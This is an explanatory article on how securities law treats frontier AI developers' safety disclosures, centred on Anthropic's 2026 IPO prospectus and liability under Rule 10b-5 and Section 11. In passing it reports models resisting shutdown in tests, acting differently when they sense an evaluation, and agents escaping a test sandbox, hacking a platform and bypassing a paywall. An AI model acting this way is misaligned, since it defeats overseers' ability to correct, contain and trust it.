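# Investor reliance on frontier AI developers' safety disclosures and who can be held liable for them

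## What AI developers tell the people who finance them

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Building these models takes far more money than a young company earns. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and planned to spend $518 billion on data centres and chips in the following years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing*. Outside financiers cover the gap, and they have reason to ask what could go wrong with the models. A model might help a criminal break into computer systems, or act against its operators' instructions, and the developer might not notice in time. A safety disclosure is any statement by an AI developer about the dangers of its models, its tests of them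 or its safeguards, whether made to investors or to the public.

Securities law penalises companies that mislead investors, but no court appears to have ruled yet on what a frontier developer told its investors about safety. The rules come from older cases, mostly in other industries.

### Who supplies the money, and what they see

Venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and other private investors buy new shares directly from AI developers in negotiated rounds. In May 2026, Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion from investors including GIC, a Singaporean state fund that co-led the round, Amazon, Temasek and Blackstone, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing lifts markets but raises AI safety fears*. Investors of this size can question management and bargain for contractual protection before they sign. What a developer tells them about safety in these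 talks rarely becomes public unless it is revealed in a dispute.

Cloud and chip companies both finance AI developers and supply them. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said that cloud companies lend to AI developers, who spend the money on the lenders' computing services. He also said that Nvidia backs large debts for OpenAI, which buys Nvidia's chips in return. Such a financier earns something from the sale even if the developer's shares later do badly, so it may be less interested in the developer's safety record.

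Bond buyers and chip lessors are lenders. Bond buyers lend the developer cash to be repaid with interest, while chip lessors buy processors and rent them to the developer. Rolfes noted that processors also serve as collateral, although they lose value with age. Lenders usually see an offering document or loan papers, which are confidential in a private deal, plus whatever the developer has published.

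Public shareholders are the last to be told and get the most formal account. Anthropic began by sending the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, a confidential draft of its registration statement. A registration statement includes the prospectus and must take effect before shares go on sale to the US public. Anthropic announced the confidential submission in a short notice that gave neither a price nor a number of shares. By August 2026 its finance chief, Krishna Rao, was reportedly taking questions from would-be investors in San Francisco, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Reportedly Being Upfront With Would-Be Investors About AI Backlash*. A draft prospectus then circulated among investors before the company published the filing on 26 October, and the shares went on sale in November. Large institutions could therefore question management well before small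 investors could read the filing. Once a company has listed, shareholders get annual and quarterly reports, and separate filings when certain important events occur.

### Five kinds of safety disclosure

Much of the safety information available to financiers comes from documents first produced for other purposes. A *safety framework*, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities require which safeguards. A *system card* is published with a model and describes the developer's tests and the model's known faults. A *risk report* is a periodic written argument that the risk from the developer's models is at a stated level. These documents have varied a good deal in how much they contain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), a study for California's governor, found that the industry had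 not yet settled on norms of transparency and recommended a "trust but verify" approach. SB 53, a California law passed later that year, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model.

The statements in these documents and in securities filings are of five kinds, which can be wrong in different ways: test results, descriptions of practice, promises about future conduct, opinions about risk, and warnings.

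A test result records what happened in a trial. Anthropic told investors that in tests its models had tried to resist shutdown, and that some behaved differently when they seemed to recognise an evaluation, according to NDTV Profit's *97 Pages Of Doom*. A description of practice records what the company does: in the same filing Anthropic wrote that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* has it. Test results and descriptions of practice are true or false on the day the developer makes them. Either the test gave that result or it did not, and either somebody makes those judgements or nobody does. (A true result may still be a poor guide to a model that can tell when it is in a test.)

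A promise is harder to prove false than a statement of fact. Alphabet, Google's parent company, committed in its AI principles to proceed only where the likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026, *Whose Risks Count?*). If Alphabet later released a model in breach of that principle, it would break the promise, but the promise would have been false when made only if the company never meant to keep it.

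An opinion about risk is similar. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic's filing includes the view that a catastrophe will become more likely as AI systems automate AI research beyond humans' ability to evaluate them. Nobody can check that prediction today, but the statement would already be false if Anthropic did not hold that view. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a prospectus, the US Supreme Court added that even a sincere opinion can mislead if the speaker leaves out known facts that undercut its basis.

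Warnings look like the safest statements for a company to make. The first risk listed in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* is that Anthropic's technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That statement cannot turn out false, because "could" allows for the possibility that nothing happens. But a warning is misleading when the company describes something that has already happened as a mere possibility. Allmendinger and colleagues cite several such cases, including that of Facebook, which paid $100 million in 2019 to settle SEC charges that it had misled investors about the misuse of user data.

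### Why safety bears on returns

Customers are the most direct link between safety and revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that businesses want models they can easily control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Days before the listing, he told investors that the company had chosen business customers because that market fitted its focus on safety, according to The Standard's *Anthropic CEO sells investors on safety, 'no jerks' culture*. JPMorgan Chase, which hosted the event, was one of the lead underwriters (banks that buy newly issued securities, or arrange their sale, and distribute them). If he is right, a serious failure would drive away the buyers Anthropic depends on most.

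Safety concerns can also limit or delay a product's release. Anthropic limited the release of its Mythos model because it was skilled at cyberattacks, and told investors that this might have cost it near-term revenue, NDTV Profit reported. OpenAI held back a new model in the autumn of 2026 after poor safety evaluation results, according to the Los Angeles Times. For shareholders, these decisions delay income but may prevent a much larger loss.

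Courts and regulators are another source of risk. Meta agreed to pay $650 million to settle an Illinois privacy case, and it shut down Facebook's face recognition eight months after a court approved the deal. In the European Union, fines for prohibited AI practices can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the Morningstar interview, Rolfes said the ways a model's failure can affect investors include legal liability, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers. He thought the danger grows as models get more autonomy and access to real systems.

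Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News reported. Without that cover, the loss would fall on the company, on its shareholders up to the full value of their shares, and after them on its lenders. Lenders earn only their interest if the model proves safe, and they may not get their money back if growth stops. Ipek Ozkardeskaya, an analyst at the bank Swissquote, pointed out in The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm* that leases, debts and power commitments remain even when expected revenue slows.

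### Whether financiers use the information

The evidence is thin and mostly concerns what analysts say investors should look at. Rolfes advised readers of Anthropic's prospectus to look for material safety incidents, governance, testing and monitoring. When the interviewer asked what he himself would watch, he named gross margin, the number of users, the number of paying users and the cost of serving them. Serena Lim of Phillip Securities Research told The Straits Times that investors might demand a higher return from AI companies in the near term as they reassess misuse and regulation. James Ooi of Tiger Brokers thought the disclosures would help in the long run because they showed that management knew the risks.

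There is little sign that the warnings put buyers off. By the fourth day of Anthropic's roadshow, the round of meetings at which a company presents its offering, investors had ordered about six times as many shares as were on sale, according to NDTV Profit. The offering valued the company at about $1.4 trillion at most, well below the $2 trillion suggested earlier in the year, but no evidence links that gap to safety. Many institutions may hardly choose between developers at all. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* predicted that most would in effect buy the whole group.

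Share prices are a better test because they reflect what investors did. On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the growth of their models' capabilities, and the heads of OpenAI and xAI agreed with him. On the next trading day Nvidia's shares fell 3.3%, Advanced Micro Devices' 4% and Micron's about 5%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). Four days before the fall, Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*, had reported that AI catastrophe was not a concern for investors. Investors seem to have reacted to the call for a slowdown, but not necessarily because they feared AI. Chip companies took some of the heaviest losses, and slower development means fewer chip sales whether or not the danger is real. Investors may also have had other reasons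 to sell, as OpenAI's chief executive had ruled out a listing that year and borrowing costs were at multi-year highs. The investor Michael Burry dismissed the executives' warnings as "hype and puffery", according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Stocks Tumble In Asian Markets After Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs Warn*. On 26 October, when Anthropic published more than 90 pages of risks, the main US share indices rose.

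Academic research is sparse and its findings are mixed. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, sorted 7,787 *Wall Street Journal* articles by type of AI risk and tested whether shares more sensitive to each type of news earned different returns. Only news about misinformation gave a reliable result: the most sensitive shares beat the least sensitive by 0.49% to 0.57% a month, after the usual adjustments for risk. This coverage peaked mainly in response to laws and policy, so the premium probably reflects uncertainty about regulation. Shen could not form a testable factor from news about failures of AI systems themselves. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average share-price loss of 21% after AI incidents, but from only five firms, all in finance. A more relevant finding, by Jiang and colleagues (cited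 by Allmendinger and colleagues), is that share prices react less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. This would be expected if investors had already taken the warning into account, but companies that disclose may also differ in other ways.

Investors learn little about actual AI failures from company filings. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, looked for 307 publicly recorded AI incidents in the filings that the US-listed companies involved made over the next 12 months. They found specific mentions of four, and three more appeared only through a legal consequence. The incidents that were disclosed tended to have already affected the company's accounts, as when General Motors reported an effect of about $478 million from Cruise, its self-driving-car business. Allmendinger and colleagues found a much higher disclosure rate, about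 half of 1,901 incidents, because they counted an incident as disclosed if a filing named the same general type of risk. By that looser standard, the share of system failures with no matching disclosure fell from 61% in 2016–19 to 19% in 2024–26. Neither study covers developers that were still private, such as OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet.

### Materiality, scienter and reliance

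An invented case shows what investors must prove when a safety disclosure is false. A developer with listed shares writes in a system card, "we test every model before release". In fact its managers, racing a competitor, released the latest model without any safety tests. Six months later a newspaper reveals this, and the share price falls from $100 to $92. Shareholders sue under Rule 10b-5, the general US ban on fraud in buying or selling securities.

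Investors who sue must show that the statement was *material*, meaning likely to matter to a reasonable investor's decision. The Supreme Court set this standard in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976). In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) it applied the standard to Rule 10b-5 and told courts to weigh an uncertain event's probability against its magnitude. Suppose the skipped tests left a 2% chance of an accident costing $100 billion. The expected loss is $2 billion, which is 10% of a $20 billion company's value but only 0.2% of a $1 trillion company's. Courts use no fixed cut-off, and the larger company's shareholders could argue that hospitals and banks buy its models because of the testing, so it would lose sales if they learned that tests were skipped, even without an accident. If the developer had written only that it "cares deeply about safety", a court would probably call this *puffery*, praise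 too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on.

*Scienter* is intent to deceive, or recklessness serious enough to count as intent. If the chief executive approved both the untested release and the sentence in the system card, the shareholders can show scienter. If the head of testing had sent repeated complaints that nobody opened, they can argue recklessness. But if a software fault had marked the tests as complete and everyone believed the record, the claim fails even though the sentence is false. US law also requires shareholders to set out facts that point strongly to scienter at the start of the case, usually before they can demand the company's internal documents. This is difficult for people who were not involved in the laboratory's testing. The law on prospectuses is stricter on the company and does not require scienter.

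*Reliance* is the link between the false statement and the decision to invest. A fund manager who read the system card and bought shares because of it can prove reliance directly, but few shareholders read system cards. In *Basic*, the Court accepted a presumption of reliance instead. Shareholders had sued Basic Incorporated, a manufacturer that had three times falsely denied holding merger talks, after selling their shares before the merger became public. The Court presumed that they had relied on the denials. In an efficient market, a share's price reflects all public information, including false statements, so anyone who trades at that price, trusting that lies have not distorted it, relies on those statements indirectly. In the invented case, if the lie about testing had held the price $8 too high, everyone who bought between the lie and the newspaper story overpaid by $8 a share, including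 those who had never heard of a system card.

To use the presumption of reliance, investors must show that the statement was public and material, that the market was efficient and that they traded before the truth came out. Signs of an efficient market include heavy trading, many analysts following the company and quick price reactions to news. The company can rebut the presumption by showing that the statement did not affect the price, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Halliburton* in 2014. In a 2021 case against Goldman Sachs, the Court added that a statement's vagueness is evidence of whether it affected the price. This matters for developers whose safety disclosures are mostly general.

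Price effects are also hard to measure in this industry. Economists compare a share's movement with that of its peers on the day of the news, but news about one AI company often moves the peers too. Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026) uses the chipmakers Intel and AMD as an example. If bad news at Intel lifts AMD's shares, a comparison with the industry can overstate or understate the effect of the news. The fall in September 2026 was an extreme case, because the essay came from the head of a company with no listed shares.

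The presumption of reliance requires a market price, which the specialised laboratories have lacked for most of their history. US courts have also doubted that newly offered shares trade in an efficient market. A venture fund, chip lessor or buyer of privately placed bonds suing for fraud over a false safety disclosure must generally prove that it knew of the disclosure and acted on it.

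## Anthropic's 2026 prospectus and who answers for it

Buyers in a registered US share offering have an easier case than investors who sue for fraud. Section 11, a provision of the Securities Act of 1933, makes a company pay for a material false statement in its registration statement even if everyone at the company believed it, and the buyers need not have read a word of it. In November 2026 Anthropic became the first of the specialised frontier laboratories to sell shares under this rule. (xAI had reached the stock market in June, but as part of SpaceX.)

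### The offering

Anthropic sent its first confidential draft to the SEC on 1 June 2026 and amended it five times before publishing anything, according to an analysis in the National Law Review (2026). In September, while the draft was still confidential, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for a slowdown, and some observers expected that Anthropic would have to rewrite the draft as a result. John Coffee, a securities scholar at Columbia Law School, pointed out in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that companies often amend their filings before an initial public offering (IPO) and can do so quickly.

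The public version of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October, still had blanks for the price and number of shares. According to its cover page, a single share owned by a company run by the seven founders carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect most of the directors. Under this unusual arrangement, ordinary buyers cannot vote the management out, so their right to sue matters more than it would at a company where they could.

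On 2 November Anthropic filed an amendment reporting third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, found that the amendment also included a new statement that Anthropic, on its own estimates, "may imminently meet" a threshold in its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The threshold is "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", meaning that AI is greatly speeding up the development of AI.

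The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November. Courts judge a prospectus by what was true at that moment, so earlier drafts and later events cannot make it false. The same day, Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, or $81.3 billion in all. The company sold 956,351,354 of them and existing holders sold the rest. The underwriters received a 30-day option to buy another 147 million. The shares opened the next morning at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Anthropic had also planned to place $26 billion of shares privately with companies including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. Buyers in such a placement have no Section 11 claim, because their shares are not issued under the registration statement.

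### What Anthropic told buyers about safety

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's public filing, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Several of the most quoted passages come from the September draft, which two Reuters reporters read before it was public. Anthropic could have changed those passages afterward, and only the final wording counts in court.

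The most unusual admission concerns *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Anthropic called this "a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" in the draft, according to Wang and Soni's *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic added that models sometimes develop abilities in training that nobody notices until customers are using them. In the public filing, it said it might then have to withdraw or retrain the model "at significant expense", as quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). Anthropic also warned that because it uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate", CBS News reported.

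These admissions help Anthropic in court. If an investor complains in 2028 that the tests missed a danger, Anthropic can answer that the prospectus warned they might. The admissions help less if Anthropic already knew of a particular danger that the tests had missed.

Anthropic also presented safety as a commercial strength, writing in the draft that "the market will reward" reliable and secure AI, but it said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Wang and Soni found no figure for its spending on safety research. The only number, from outside the filing, was that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in one sample week in July went to safety work.

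Anthropic can probably lawfully leave out how much it spends on safety. Section 11 covers omissions of facts that SEC rules require in a registration statement and of facts needed to keep something else in it from being misleading. No SEC rule requires companies to report safety spending separately, so an investor would have to find a sentence that is misleading without the figure. Boston 25 News quoted the filing as saying that "frontier AI companies must invest in safety and alignment", but that sentence doesn't commit Anthropic to any amount. The omission would matter more if Anthropic had written that safety spending grows with the business while it was cutting that spending.

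Anthropic warned buyers that safety restrictions might make its models improve more slowly than those of rivals that accept fewer, in a passage quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. More than 80% of the last quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, so a delay in releasing a new one would soon reduce sales.

Readers disagreed about whether all this was too much or too little. Byron Deeter, whose firm had invested in Anthropic, praised its "unique set of disclosures" in an interview cited in The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?*. The blogger thezvi, who read the public filing closely, thought Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety to sound like a normal company.

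### Who is liable

Section 11 names the people whom a buyer can sue:

- the issuer, here Anthropic
- everyone who signed the registration statement, which must include the chief executive, the finance chief, the chief accounting officer and a majority of the directors
- every other director, and anyone who agreed to appear in it as a future director
- every underwriter, of which Anthropic had 22, led by Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley
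- auditors and other experts who consented to appear as having prepared or certified part of it, but only for that part

Section 15 also extends liability to anyone who controls a liable person, unless the controller neither knew nor had reason to know the facts behind the claim. Investors could try to use it against the founders' company because it holds 50.1% of the vote. An outside group that tests Anthropic's models is liable under Section 11 only if it consented to be named as an expert.

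Everyone on the list except the issuer has a due diligence defence, which protects them if they investigated reasonably and believed the statement to be true. Congress withheld this defence from the issuer, which receives the investors' money and is best placed to know the facts. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the issuer's liability as virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements. The hypothetical developer whose software had wrongly marked skipped tests as complete would escape a Rule 10b-5 claim, but it would be liable if its statement about testing appeared in a prospectus, and its directors and banks would have to show due diligence to avoid liability.

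Anthropic could still argue that the statement was true or immaterial, that the buyer knew the truth or sued too late, or that something else caused the loss. It could not use the SEC's review as a defense, and the cover of its filing carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged the filing's accuracy. Coffee said that the SEC's sign-off on the disclosures would limit Anthropic's liability for securities fraud if disaster struck, but that is right only in the sense that it is hard to sue over a fully disclosed risk.

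Section 11 covers a system card or risk report on Anthropic's website only if the prospectus reproduces the document or incorporates it by reference. Otherwise, shareholders suing over a false system card would normally have to rely on Rule 10b-5 and prove scienter.

### Reliance, tracing and time limits

A Section 11 claimant does not normally have to prove reliance. The price of a new issue depends on what the company and its banks tell the market, so the law treats every buyer as having relied on the registration statement. But once the company has published an earnings statement covering at least twelve months after the effective date, later buyers must prove reliance, though not that they read the registration statement. For Anthropic this will probably happen in early 2028, when it reports its 2027 results and buyers have more recent information than the prospectus.

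Tracing is more often an obstacle, because buyers must show that their shares were issued under the registration statement they are challenging. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the business-messaging company Slack had listed without a conventional offering. On the same day, 118 million registered shares and 165 million unregistered ones became tradable. Fiyyaz Pirani bought 250,000 shares over several months and could not tell which kind he had. The Supreme Court held unanimously that Section 11 covers only registered shares, and in 2025 an appeals court ordered the dismissal of Pirani's case.

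Anthropic's first buyers are better placed than later ones to prove that their shares came from the offering. In a conventional IPO, existing holders sign lock-up agreements not to sell for a while, and until those expire, nearly every share on the market comes from the offering. But Anthropic set up about 23 possible release dates or events, according to the National Law Review. After the first release, old and new shares mix in the accounts of the central depository that holds most US shares, and nobody can tell them apart. Showing that shares very probably came from the offering is not enough. In *Krim v. pcOrder.com* (2005), an appeals court turned away investors who had bought when 99.85% of the shares in the market came from the offering. People who received shares directly from the underwriters can still prove the origin of their shares from their account records, but most later buyers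 cannot.

Buyers must sue within one year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the false statement, and no later than three years after the offering. For Anthropic, the three-year limit ends in November 2029. The Supreme Court has ruled that a pending class action does not extend this limit for investors who want to bring their own suit. Three years is usually enough time to catch false revenue figures, which tend to come out within a year or two. But a hidden defect in a model, or a test result that the model had gamed, could go unnoticed for more than three years, and the claim would lapse before anyone knew of it.

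### Forecasts, opinions and warnings

Much of what Anthropic told buyers about safety was about the future. Listed companies usually have strong protection for such statements under a safe harbour that Congress passed in 1995. A company is not liable to private investors for a forecast if the forecast came with meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot show that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded IPOs, and the usual explanation is that a company new to the market has no public record against which investors can judge its forecasts. Anthropic must therefore rely on an older doctrine developed by judges, under which specific warnings can make a forecast immaterial. General warnings are not enough, and the doctrine does not cover statements about the present or the past.

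The Supreme Court set a separate test for opinions in *Omnicare* (2015). Omnicare, a company that supplied drugs to nursing homes, wrote in a registration statement that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The US government later sued it over kickbacks, and investors sued because the belief had turned out to be wrong. The Court held that a company is not liable merely because its opinion was wrong. An opinion is untrue if the speaker does not hold it or if it contains a false fact. It is misleading if the speaker leaves out facts about how it was formed that conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. The Court gave the example of a company that says "we believe our conduct is lawful" without having asked a lawyer, when investors expect such an opinion to rest on legal advice. A company need not report that one junior lawyer had doubts, because investors don't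 expect every adviser to have agreed.

The same reasoning applies to a developer's opinion that its models are safe enough to release. Investors would expect that opinion to rest on tests. If nobody had run any, or if the safety team as a whole had objected, the opinion would mislead even if the chief executive sincerely held it. One researcher's dissent would probably not make it misleading. Outside criticism is a harder case. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the evaluation group METR questioned the methods behind Anthropic's risk report shortly before the public filing, though it agreed that the risk was low. A prospectus that repeated the report's conclusion and omitted the criticism might mislead, but Anthropic could answer that the review was already public.

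Alphabet and Facebook both had to defend warnings about risks that had already occurred. In March 2018 Google discovered a fault that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+. Alphabet then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that investors could sue, since a warning about what might happen can suggest that it has not happened yet. In 2023 the same court went further in a case against Facebook. The company had warned that improper access to user data could harm its business when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet suffered when it gave the warning, but the court answered that the misuse itself was the risk that had come true. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed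 it in 2024 without deciding the case. Another appeals court has taken the narrower view that investors do not read a risk factor as a report on the present. The Alphabet and Facebook cases arose under Rule 10b-5, but Section 11 also requires a misleading statement, so the same reasoning applies there too.

Anthropic had plenty of incidents to disclose. Since July 2026, leading laboratories had reported a series of cases where AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) acted outside their limits. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* reported that Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and found that its agents, too, had broken out of a supposedly isolated test environment. NDTV's *Anthropic Unveils Blockbuster IPO Plan As First-Half Losses Hit $80 Billion* (2026) reported that on the day of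 the public filing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had got around a paywall to reach voter data in the state of Georgia. The data were publicly available for a fee, and Anthropic said Claude had not entered the registration system or changed any records.

If the prospectus had said only that models "could" act without permission, investors could have used the argument that worked against Alphabet. Anthropic reduced this risk by citing the recent cybersecurity incidents as an example, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026), and by reporting that its models had resisted shutdown in tests. Such a claim would now have to rest on a serious incident that Anthropic knew about on 18 November and had not disclosed anywhere.

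### What a buyer could recover

Congress fixed the measure of damages in the statute. A buyer can claim the price paid, but never more than the offering price, minus the price at which the buyer sold before suing. A buyer who still holds the shares subtracts their value on the day of the suit. That value is usually the market price, though courts can depart from it, for instance after a panic. If the buyer sells during the suit at a higher price, the claim shrinks accordingly. For Anthropic, with an offering price of $83, the formula gives these results:

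| Bought at | Sold at | Loss per share | Maximum claim per share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $83.00 (offering price) | $60.00 | $23.00 | $23.00 |
| $111.50 (first trade) | $60.00 | $51.50 | $23.00 |
| $97.17 (first day's close) | $90.00 | $7.17 | nothing |
| $70.00 (after a fall) | $60.00 | $10.00 | $10.00 |

The person who bought at the opening price therefore bears $28.50 of the loss alone. Nobody has a claim while the shares trade above $83, even if the prospectus is false. If the price fell to $60 and every one of the 980 million shares supported a full claim, the total would be 980 million × $23, or $22.5 billion. It would be $25.9 billion if the underwriters bought all the extra shares under their option. The real figure would be lower, because some buyers will have sold at a profit and many later buyers could not trace their shares.

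Defendants can also reduce the damages by proving that something other than the false statement caused part of the fall. If comparable AI shares dropped 15% over the same period for unrelated reasons, that would account for $12.45 of the fall (15% of $83) and leave damages of $10.55 a share, or $10.3 billion for the whole offering. If the price had already slipped to $75 before anyone learned the truth, the defendants would argue that the false statement could not have caused the first $8 of the fall, which would reduce the claim to $15 a share.

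Under Section 11, the defendants must prove what caused the investors' loss, while in a Rule 10b-5 case the investors must prove it. The difference could decide a case about AI safety. If a model caused a serious accident that revealed skipped tests, and the shares fell by a third within a day, part of the fall would reflect the false claim about testing. The rest would reflect lawsuits, lost customers and fear of new regulation, which might have followed an accident with a fully tested model as well. Economists would struggle to separate these effects, and under Section 11 that uncertainty counts against the defendants.

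Anthropic could probably pay damages. According to thezvi's figures from the filing, it had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the offering brought in up to $79 billion more, but it also has $895.4 billion of purchase commitments and leases. Current shareholders would bear the cost of any payment, so investors who still hold shares would partly be paying themselves and partly paying those who had sold. Each underwriter's liability is capped at the total offering price of the shares it underwrote, so a bank that took a tenth of the offering could owe at most $8.1 billion. Outside directors who did not know of the falsehood pay only in proportion to their share of the blame.

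### Safety promises that Anthropic can revise

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the older versions set out capability levels, the safeguards required at each, and a commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the company's unilateral commitments with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports with external review, and an appendix on commitments relating to competitors. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. By July the current version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

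Some people had taken the old commitment as binding. One commenter on the LessWrong post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled Anthropic employees saying that the policy was an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. thezvi argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. None of these people could sue under Section 11, because the promise did not appear in a registration statement and they had not bought registered shares.

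A share buyer who relied on the current policy would have to argue from the prospectus. In the 2 November text, Anthropic told investors that it was close to a threshold in its safety framework, and a reasonable reader would expect stricter safeguards to follow. If Anthropic's managers had decided by 18 November to move the threshold or weaken the requirements it triggers, their silence would make the passage misleading. The words "may imminently meet" raise the same problem as Alphabet's warnings, because they would be misleading if Anthropic's own estimates showed that it had already met the definition. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, METR reported on 5 November, between the amendment and the effective date, that capability on well-specified tasks at Anthropic was improving about twice as fast as before. Whether that is "dramatically accelerated progress" depends on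 the policy's definition and on Anthropic's internal figures, which shareholders could probably demand only after a judge let their case proceed.

Anthropic has a good answer to the broader complaint that it might break its promises. It publishes each version of the policy with a number, a date and a list of changes, and the press reported the retreat from unilateral commitments eight months before the offering, so a buyer in November could hardly claim to have taken the policy for a guarantee. A promise that Anthropic later abandons was also not necessarily false when made. Investors' claims about the policy are therefore much stronger when they concern facts, such as whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold or followed its own procedure, than when they concern what it would do next year.

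Anthropic also has two safety frameworks. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, has criticised the company for writing a weaker one to comply with California's SB 53, with no binding provisions on how it uses models internally. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, recounts that Amodei replied by listing decisions that had cost the company money, including delaying its Mythos model. If a prospectus cited the stricter framework when only the weaker one bound the company, it might mislead investors about how firm Anthropic's safeguards were.

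### The training delay of 30 November

Twelve days after the registration statement took effect, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. Pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from vast amounts of data, would start in January instead of November. The company wanted to use the delay of at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making models act as their developers intend). According to Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* (2026), Amodei said that no security breach had prompted the decision and that the delay might grow.

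An investor might object that the prospectus had suggested otherwise. In thezvi's reading of the October filing, Anthropic would accept outside evaluators but would not slow down unless the whole industry did. The investor could add that a run due to start in November had presumably already slipped by the 18th, so the managers must have known. The investor could also argue that a six-week delay is material because most revenue comes from recent models and American laboratories are often only a few months apart.

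The objection is much weaker if a passage that Tech Trenches, a technology blog, quotes from the October filing is accurate. Anthropic wrote among its risk factors that it had "recently" chosen to delay pretraining a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the model against theft, which is consistent with a six-week delay. The essay gave alignment as a further reason and disclosed a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to develop better ones, but buyers already knew that safety measures could slow the company down. The cover page also disclosed that Anthropic must by law balance their financial interests against its public purpose. Buyers also had no loss to claim, because the shares rose about 7% on the day of the essay. However, index funds had to buy the shares at that day's close, so the rise may have had little to do with the delay.

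The opposite claim, that no delay took place, would be more interesting. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, so nobody can confirm the delay. If there was none, the passage in the prospectus misdescribed Anthropic's practice. Whether that was material would depend on how much investors valued the caution. A court could use internal emails and records of computer use to determine whether there was a delay. Section 11 does not cover Amodei's statements since the offering. At the opening bell on 19 November, he promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe. If he did not mean it, shareholders would have to sue under Rule 10b-5, and the company would probably call the promise puffery.

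### Where shareholders could sue

No shareholder appears to have sued over the offering as of early December 2026, which is unsurprising because every reported share price since trading began has been above $83. Anthropic's charter may determine where any suit would be heard.

Investors can bring Section 11 claims in state or federal court. State-court filings rose from 13 in 2017 to 52 in 2019, according to Paul, Weiss' *Using Federal Forum Provisions to Nix State Securities Cases*. Companies responded with charter clauses that require shareholders to bring these claims in federal court but leave the claims themselves intact. Delaware's Supreme Court upheld such clauses in *Salzberg* (2020). Paul, Weiss' *California State Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal of Securities Act Claims* reports that a California appeals court enforced the clause of the electric carmaker Rivian in favour of both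 the company and its underwriters.

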